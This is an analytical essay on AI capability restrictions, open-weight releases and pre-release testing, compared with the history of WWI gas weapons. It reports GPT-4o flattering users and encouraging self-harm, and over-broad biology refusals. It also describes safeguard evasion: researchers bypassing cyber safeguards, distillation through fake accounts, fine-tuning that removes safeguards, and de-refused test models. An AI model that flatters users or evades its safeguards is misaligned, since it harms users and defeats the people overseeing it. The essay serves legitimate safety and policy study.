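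Biologists lost more than the average suggests. At launch, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions from Fable 5, including ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic had expected the restrictions to frustrate legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company improved its classifiers.

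Given that choice, the broad block was probably right. Programmers, lawyers and most other users got the new model at once, and biologists could still use the previous one. The block would have been much harder to defend if Anthropic had kept it. On 7 August the company retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Patients, students and doctors gained most from the change.

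Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that it was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Developing a drug can require studying toxins. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A chemist looking for a better antidote than British anti-lewisite would have met the same restriction, because the work involves both toxicology and molecular design.

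These researchers needed Mythos, but vetted access took time to arrive. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the company had enrolled only the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it set up with the US government. Access was limited to American organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives an example of what researchers without access were missing. Outside laboratories tested proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to particular targets in the body, an early step towards many drugs, and nearly half of the proteins worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent.

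Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that the company had expanded the programmes for biology and cybersecurity by 9 November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The loss in general scientific performance had also become small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. That benchmark covers far more than biology, so it probably understates the loss to a virologist.

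The same page shows how quickly the restricted capability spread to other models. In a test of protein design, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent without its safeguards, compared with 79.1 for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1 for Mythos 5.2. The cheaper Opus 5.5 had thus overtaken Mythos 5.1, the most restricted model two months earlier. If Anthropic wants to restrict the capability and not just one model, it has to extend the safeguards to each model that catches up, and it does apply some to Opus.

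Mythos customers also accept less privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to look for misuse. A drug company might reasonably object to leaving its unpublished work on another company's servers. After complaints, Anthropic designed a system that checks for misuse while the data stay under the customer's control, but the system was still not generally available in November.

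### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed a much harsher restriction. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to do some cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable or Mythos. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. In response to the order, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

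The public evidence for this was thin. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and that it had received no detailed written justification, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It also maintained that the Amazon researchers had not obtained anything that only a Mythos-class model could produce. If so, the added risk was small. A rule based on nationality also fit the problem poorly, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

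The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic reduced these interruptions by about 60 per cent in September, partly by letting anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, though not to write attacks that exploit them.

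Anthropic could probably have developed the same classifier while the models were still available, so it is doubtful that the suspension was necessary. The government may also have wanted to show that it could stop a release. The German broadcaster DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The suspension did show an advantage of hosted models, since a developer can withdraw one from all users at once and restore it later with better safeguards.

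### The first signs of attempted misuse

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that between December and August it had stopped five users or groups whose work could have helped develop biological weapons. In two cases, researchers wanted help with experiments to make dangerous viruses more potent. Scientists also do such experiments to prepare for pandemics, and *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it difficult to judge anyone's intentions. The company did not think an attack was imminent.

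Anthropic concluded that researchers linked to hostile governments were doing a significant amount of dual-use work and routinely got around its access controls. Much of the evidence on uplift may not apply to these users, because the trials mostly tested novices, while the people Anthropic caught seem to have been trained scientists with institutional support. Similar people made Clark I and lewisite. A block on biology questions can inconvenience such users, but they are better able than a lone amateur to disguise a request or open an account under another name.

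Anthropic argued that it needs to know who its users are and to keep some record of what they do. This is a reasonable case for trusted access, though honest scientists would have to give up some privacy because a few others might misuse the model. Trusted access also does not help if a user copies the model's abilities instead of asking for a weapon directly. In distillation, people collect a model's answers in bulk, often through thousands of fake accounts, and train another model on them. That second model may have no safeguards. Anthropic made distillation harder in Fable 5.1, but at first only for new accounts.

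### What outside testers found in GPT-6.2 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it let SecureBio test several versions of the model with different safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. It received corrected versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November.

The model did not seem much more dangerous than its predecessor. It scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology problems, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, while human experts scored about 22 per cent. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on some other biology tests. These scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

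OpenAI's two main layers of safeguards are separate classifiers that block a request and training that makes the model itself refuse. OpenAI provided one version with the classifiers switched off, so the testers could see whether the model would refuse on its own. Earlier models had refused every request in one hazardous set, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

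Ordinary users would not have encountered this weakness directly, because the versions with full safeguards refused all of these requests during testing. But the second layer matters when the first fails or a developer switches off the classifiers for a trusted customer. OpenAI might have found the problem itself, but it had not fixed it in the version it gave to SecureBio.

Testing worked well here because the testers were looking for a specific, repairable fault and did not have to predict who would misuse the model or whether an attack would succeed. Haber's staff had a harder task in 1917. They had to judge from laboratory work how Clark I would perform against soldiers in good masks, and they were wrong. SecureBio's result also covers only the requests it tried, so a model that refuses all of them may still answer others.

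### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

Companies chose most of these restrictions themselves. No law required OpenAI to classify ChatGPT agent as high-risk, or Anthropic to block biology questions or divide one model into Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's High and Critical ratings come from the companies' own policies, which they can change. In September 2026, Bettelheim and Owens still described the American system for discussing such risks as voluntary consultation between laboratories and federal officials. The clear exception is the suspension in June, when the government used its existing power over exports.

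The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks to the public, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act lets the developer decide which safeguards reduce a risk enough, at least until the Commission objects.

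A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code generally calls for independent outside testing of the riskiest models, so OpenAI is not allowing SecureBio's testing purely as a favour. A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated text and images. Anthropic says that the Act required it to add an invisible watermark to text from models released after 2 August 2026, and to give eligible organisations a way to detect it. The watermark may help expose fake documents, but it does not prevent a model from helping with a weapon.

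California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

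The California law makes some voluntary promises legally binding, because a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it can face a penalty. It also requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did. The law does not require a licence or official approval before a release.

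## Open-weight models and releases that cannot be withdrawn

In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer because it had not published the weights. A developer that publishes them loses this option. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the old version when outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. At the time of the paper, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

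Publishing model weights is like publishing a thesis in that copies persist and the author cannot control who uses them. In 1918, Julius Nieuwland could not have withdrawn the paragraph about a poisonous tar in his thesis.

But a model gives its user much more help than a thesis. Winford Lee Lewis learned of Nieuwland's paragraph only because a colleague remembered it, and he needed years of training to use it. A model can supply a fact that the user did not know to look for, explain it in simpler terms and answer questions when something goes wrong. People can also train a downloaded model further, which may make it better at a particular task. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

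A large model is harder to use in one way, because it needs expensive hardware. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. An attacker could rent a suitable machine, so the hardware requirement probably stops casual users more than determined ones.

Nieuwland also knew what his thesis contained. But a developer cannot learn what a model can do by reading its weights, so it has to run tests. Before an open release, the developer also has to consider what the model could do after other people modify it.

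### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. According to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, chief executive Sam Altman still had reservations in July and wanted more safety tests.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered this a poor measure of risk, because a determined attacker would change the model before using it. They worked at OpenAI and could make such changes themselves, so they trained private versions of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the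 millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch.

In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's High threshold and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI answered no to both questions. On its own biology tests, the strengthened model scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High, on one test and lower on the rest. It did much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. An internal safety group reviewed the results and agreed that the model had not reached High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. In separate tests run with SecureBio, the strengthened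 versions scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. OpenAI had not strengthened the rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much the release would add.

This was a sensible way to test the model, and more realistic than the US Army's trials of lewisite on tethered animals. OpenAI tested the sort of model an attacker would have, and did so while it could still withhold the weights.

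The results still left little margin for error. In July, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it was, so it did not know exactly where the danger began. A score close to o3's was reassuring only if the company had rated o3 correctly. The tests were also mainly questions and computer tasks. They covered only the training methods available in 2025, but people could keep applying newer methods to their copies.

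METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, provided useful outside scrutiny of how OpenAI had done the tests but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI later relied on the same worst-case estimate when it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. It reasoned that the estimate still applied because it had adapted them from gpt-oss without any new biological or cybersecurity data.

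Later comparisons suggest that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b added little in general ability to what its rivals had already released. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, gives it 140.8 and the May 2025 version of R1 142.2, a difference well within the margin of error. The index does not measure biological risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with closed models on an index of general ability. Kimi scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between the publication of its weights and the first public release of a closed model that scored at least as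 well.

Two other sources give estimates for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models on individual skills and long simulated attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Ability compared | Time behind closed models |
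|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | General (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | General (Raschka) | 175 days |

The gap between open and closed models has not narrowed steadily. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In cybersecurity, however, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from where it stood for most of 2025, between six and ten months. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, so they do not show how far open models trail in biology or chemistry.

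When models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Developers may also have stronger models they haven't released, so open models may be further behind than comparisons with released models show.

GLM-5.3 shows how developers and defenders can use the delay. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy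 Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. It had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but a company can enforce these only on its own service. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found the model's safeguards weak and concluded that it significantly increased what malicious users could do. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also acknowledged that the model could help defenders.

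GLM-5.3 was probably not as capable as Mythos Preview. If it was six or seven months behind closed models in August, it matched those from early 2026, before Anthropic's announcement. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's restriction therefore seems to have given defenders at least four months to repair software, much longer than the two weeks Z.ai gave its partners.

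### Filtering the training data

Because users can remove most safeguards from a downloaded model, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it by filtering its training data. In October 2026 a team from AISI, Oxford University and other institutions reported a careful test of this approach on protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of known proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers typically publish the weights.

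In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained on filtered data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while narrower filters removed, for example, only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

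The team measured how closely each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the score rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest models trained on all the data. When the team removed all viral proteins from the training data, it rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. In the largest model, filtering lowered the score on viral proteins by 0.124. The team also tested how well the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch each other. Filtering lowered the largest model's score on this test by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and raised it slightly for others.

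Filtering thus weakened the targeted ability with little harm to other abilities, and it had a greater effect on larger models. But the protection was uneven, since most of the drop in the mutation test came from retroviruses and the filter made almost no difference for some other virus families. The protection may also not last, because users with modest resources could undo it.

Results from general language models are mixed. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. This cut the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent and preserved their useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained without material on dual-use biology kept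 their general abilities and were unusually resistant to tampering. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but saw no clear effect when it compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets.

Half of a large dataset may have been enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better when developers remove a whole scientific field rather than a narrow topic. But broader filtering also takes more away from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers who need a model that understands viral proteins. Casper and colleagues also doubt whether filtering can separate skills as closely connected as attacking and defending computers.

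### The case for publishing weights

Independent research is probably the best reason to publish weights. Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot change it halfway through a study. DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model close to the best then available. Even AISI, which stresses the risks, needs weights for some of its research. A developer could give them privately to researchers it trusts, but it would then control who could examine the model.

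Openness can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

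Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 give both men some support. The model scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Fable 5's 83.8, but it was worse than Fable 5 at exploiting them. This suits defenders, who need to find a flaw to repair it but rarely need a finished attack. But GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them, so this advantage may be temporary. A repair also helps a hospital only if somebody installs it.

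Another argument is that open models stop a few companies from controlling a technology everyone depends on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares this with the early web, when, in Mozilla's view, one company tried to control how people reached it. Mozilla makes open-source software, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the effect on prices is easy to see. AISI estimated that a long cybersecurity test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. Customers can also keep using an open model after its developer loses interest.

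Without open models, people in poorer countries may have no access to AI at all. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. The first trusted access programmes for biology admitted only American organisations, so a biologist in Kenya could not have joined them but could have downloaded an open model.

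Some of these benefits do not depend on publishing the most capable models. A model that recognises diseased cassava leaves gives a weapon-maker very little help, so a limit on dangerous capabilities could exempt it. The biologist's case is harder because researchers may need the restricted abilities, as drug developers did with Fable 5.

### Marginal risk and its limits

Wallace and colleagues offer a carefully tested recent version of the marginal-risk argument, in which they call the added risk "differential harm". The argument is that if a new model is no more dangerous than the best open one already available, withholding it sacrifices its benefits and prevents almost no harm. If it is more dangerous, the developer should weigh its benefits against only the additional harm it could enable, not all the harm it could help with.

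A developer can hardly be blamed for giving attackers something they already had, but this argument depends heavily on what counts as already available. Another open model is a fair comparison, because nobody can withdraw it either. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. That is a weaker basis for comparison, because OpenAI can improve those safeguards or close an attacker's account.

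Small additions also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Suppose every developer accepts releasing a model that scores four points higher than the best existing open model, about the margin by which the strengthened gpt-oss beat R1-0528 in the SecureBio tests. After ten such releases, the baseline would be 40 points higher.

Something similar has happened with general ability. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it treated as an upper limit. Less than nine months later, by April 2026, Moonshot had published Kimi K2.6, an open model that scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, while o3 scores 147.3. No single open release had to be reckless for open models to pass that limit.

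A defender of openness can reply that one developer's refusal would not have stopped this, because the others would have continued. That is a good answer for a company that is behind. When Amazon published Ergo in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored 14 points higher on Raschka's index, so Ergo added little general ability to what people could download. The answer is poor for Moonshot, whose release had raised the baseline four weeks earlier, and weaker still for a government, which can set a rule for many developers at once.

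Mistakes can also do more harm when a release cannot be undone. If a developer wrongly holds back a model, it can publish the weights later, and users lose only the benefits they would have had in the meantime. Suppose those benefits are worth $b$ a month and $T$ months of further testing would reveal a serious hazard if there were one. If the chance of such a hazard is $p$ and the harm it would cause is $L$, waiting is worthwhile when $pL > bT$. With a 1 per cent chance and a three-month wait, the harm would have to exceed 300 months' worth of benefits. A model that might help somebody start an epidemic could easily exceed that threshold, while a cassava model is unlikely to.

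The calculation assumes that nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model during the wait. Several companies are only months apart, so another may well publish one, which reduces the value of one developer's caution. Old models also matter less as better ones appear. Copies of gpt-oss-120b will probably exist for decades, but an attacker already has little reason to choose it.

A model that is good enough to do harm remains dangerous after better models are released. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The developers of these generators cannot withdraw the copies, and offenders have no reason to stop using them when better models appear.

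In August 2026 the White House planned a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the exemption covered American companies' models and that the government did not intend to publish the framework. Mozilla reports that the government had also debated banning open models but decided against it.

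Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can still repair a closed model after somebody finds a fault. The plan to review closed models first would leave out open releases, though it has some logic, since closed models usually reach a new capability months earlier. A review need not lead to a ban. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers try partial access before publishing the weights, so that they can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

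## How far the comparison between war gases and AI holds

An AI developer can try giving partial access to a model before publishing its weights. The German army had no comparable option with Clark I in 1917, because it never meant to give the weapon to anyone else. Other differences between war gases and AI models also affect which lessons carry over. The table applies the five opening questions to the main cases. Withholding means deciding not to develop or use a weapon, or not making a finding or model fully available.

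| Case | What people knew beforehand | Warnings | Who could withhold it | Likely effect of withholding | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | An old idea, but no working weapon | General fears | Governments acting together | Perhaps some restraint until 1915 | Almost none |
| Chlorine at Ypres, 1915 | A common industrial gas, known to be toxic | Deserters and German officers, without effect | German command | Probably a later start to lethal gas warfare | A local success that Germany could not exploit |
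| Clark I, 1917 | A compound from 1878 that might get through masks | Haber, that the advantage would not last | German command | Few casualties avoided | Almost none, unless the rule covered the dye and drug industry |
| Mustard gas, 1917 | A compound in a standard handbook | Haber, about retaliation | German command | Many casualties avoided | A military advantage for about a year |
| Lewisite, 1904–1918 | A poisonous tar in a thesis | The thesis itself | Nieuwland, then the US Army | A few months' delay at most, if Nieuwland had left it out | Almost none for one paragraph |
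| GPT-2, 2019 | Fluent text, no known misuse | OpenAI | OpenAI, for about six months | Unknown, probably small | Small |
| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | Predicted toxicity that nobody tested | The company's own test | The company, though similar software was public | Unknown, probably small | Small for one method, large for all such models |
| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Tests could not rule out serious help with weapons | The developers' tests | Each developer | Unknown | Some harmless requests refused |
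| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Scores of a deliberately strengthened version | OpenAI's tests | OpenAI, until publication | Small, because similar open models existed | Loss of a free model |
| Fable 5 and the Mythos models, 2026 | Strong results in biology and cybersecurity | Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, until other models caught up | Months for defenders to repair software; unknown in biology | Biologists lost access for weeks or months |
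| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Better than planned at finding software flaws | Z.ai | Z.ai, until publication | Two weeks for its partners to prepare | Two weeks' delay |

The burden a restriction imposes seems to depend more on how broad it is than on how early it comes. The ban on gas shells was the earliest restriction in the table and one of the least burdensome. Anthropic had strong test results when it blocked biology questions from Fable 5, but the block also stopped people from asking about their symptoms. Early restrictions tend to be broad because nobody yet knows what to target. The delegates of 1899 avoided this by banning one use of gas without restricting the chemistry.

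During the war, people who saw a danger could rarely do much about it. For example, British intelligence did not follow up prisoners' warnings before Ypres, according to the Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare*. With AI, the warning usually comes from the developer's own tests, so it reaches the people who decide whether to release the model. But they also stand to gain from the release, which gives them a reason to read an unclear result favourably. Outside testers such as SecureBio reduce this problem only if the developer gives them access and enough time.

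### What one precedent can show

The table's eleven rows are weaker evidence than their number may suggest, because many of the cases are related. Five concern a few gases and mostly the same war, and Fritz Haber was involved in three of them. OpenAI or Anthropic made the decision in four of the six AI cases. The table also favors gases that armies used or nearly used, because those are the ones we remember. It leaves out the hundreds of arsenicals that German researchers tested and rejected, as well as technologies such as 3D printing, which worried experts but has so far done less harm than they feared.

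Historians of nuclear weapons have the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Some include the caveats that there is only one case to learn from, that the surviving record may be biased, and that nobody can rerun history with one decision changed.

Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be very similar. Nuclear history supplies examples of failed policies and concepts such as deterrence. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. In 1946 the United States proposed placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it.

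This favourable conclusion may partly reflect how Hatz chose the works. The review covers only writers who tried to draw lessons from nuclear history, and people who think the comparison worthless are unlikely to write such papers. But Hatz also discusses the critics at length, and she replies convincingly that if a policy worked for uranium and would clearly fail for software, it is useful to know why.

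The ban on gas shells is enough to refute the claim that any restriction made before a weapon exists must hold back useful research. Clark I shows that even a well-funded expert with test results can badly misjudge which weapon will matter. But these are single cases, so they cannot show what share of today's warnings about AI are correct.

In the works Hatz reviewed, Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited or ambiguous success when he urged colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the atomic bomb existed. Ord described how Soviet spies got through the security around the wartime bomb project, and concluded that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak too. German chemists apparently made lewisite without a spy. Together these cases are fairly good evidence that ideas can't be kept secret from a rival state for long, but they are little help in judging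 whether secrecy works against anyone weaker than a state.

In one respect, war gases resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do. Hatz lists private companies' leading role in AI among its main differences from early nuclear technology, which governments controlled. Private companies also made chlorine and phosgene in ordinary factories for civilian customers before any army wanted them.

Governments may not be able to repeat the success of the Chemical Weapons Convention with AI. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with successful cases of arms control, including chemical weapons, and judges AI less favourable for cooperation on most of eight dimensions. One obstacle is the number of developers. Suppose each developer gains $g$ by breaking an agreement, and the resulting harm $H$ falls equally on all $N$ developers. A developer then gains more than it loses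 by breaking the agreement whenever $g > H/N$. If $g$ is 2 and $H$ is 10, each of four developers would keep the agreement because breaking it would lose them 2.5, but each of ten would break it because they would lose only 1.

The mathematics in Dasdan's paper is sound, and a computer has checked the proofs, but the comparison with arms control rests on Dasdan's judgement. The history of gas weapons partly supports the comparison. Britain would have given up almost nothing by joining the ban on gas shells in 1899, but it joined only on 30 August 1907, according to the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907). France alone stopped the Washington treaty of 1922.

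### States then, individuals now

The users of war gases were states with factories. According to HistoryNet, the US War Department realised in September 1918 that it would need twice as much lewisite as planned, so it ordered new equipment and changed the plant's layout. Much of AI policy, by contrast, is about people with limited training. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for stricter safeguards depend on how much a model would help a novice or somebody with basic technical training.

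Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* explains why this difference matters. A publication helps an attacker most if the attacker is skilled enough to apply it but could not have discovered it alone, a range of ability the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Less skilled attackers cannot use the publication, and more skilled ones would have found the knowledge anyway.

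The German and American gas programmes had large numbers of trained chemists, and secrecy has the least effect on groups like them. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether withholding an AI model would stop an amateur. The wartime record doesn't show that withholding works against amateurs either, since it includes almost none.

The zone also depends on what a researcher publishes. In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, a new idea helps skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves, while working code helps people with less skill. A model's weights help people who could not afford to train one. A chatbot that can explain a thesis to a beginner can probably help people who lack the skill to use the thesis alone, although Active Site's 2025 trial suggests that this help could not yet replace laboratory practice.

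People often object that withholding a model is futile because hostile states can build their own. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that we should consider all the possible wrongdoers, not just the most capable. This answers the objection well, but a policy designed only for novices would miss the trained scientists Anthropic seems to have caught in 2026.

They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This conflicts with the marginal-risk argument. Their question is the better one for a government or a professional body, but a company acting alone has to give some weight to what its rivals will do.

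### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing information about a danger can also help people protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe think this works well for flaws in ordinary software, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. It works less well for physical objects. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

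The 2020 paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would often do security more harm than good. Many of the misuses it considers exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people's habit of trusting a familiar voice is hard to change. The paper deals only with security and leaves out the wider scientific and economic benefits of openness. It also predates models that can find large numbers of software flaws. Defenders who used Mythos Preview benefited from the quick repairs that the paper describes, so its conclusion may be too pessimistic for cybersecurity.

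Defence against gas falls somewhere between software and locks. British troops soon had masks, and Britain did not need Germany to publish anything to make them. Lewisite required a more specific defence. The Oxford biochemists found it only in 1941, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *Father Nieuwland and the Dew of Death*. The chemistry had appeared in print twenty years earlier. When a defence takes that long to find, publication may help attackers for many years before it helps anyone else.

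A sensible policy would consider each of a model's abilities separately. Giving defenders early access makes sense for software flaws, which they can repair, but less sense for a new poison if nobody has an antidote or a way to detect it.

### Factories, copies and monitoring

Germany's lead in mustard gas came mostly from its factories and experience, which spies could not steal. AI developers have a similar lead while training a model, because training requires expensive chips and skilled staff. Publishing the weights ends that lead at once, because anyone can then copy the model for almost nothing.

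Several of the works that Hatz reviewed therefore propose controlling advanced chips, much as governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so governments can restrict them more easily than ideas. But a country without enough chips to train a model may still be able to run one published by others. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

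Physical obstacles still limit some kinds of misuse. Making a chemical weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill, but a cyberattack is software, so a capable model can do much more of the work. The wartime experience is therefore a better guide to AI in chemistry than to AI in cybersecurity.

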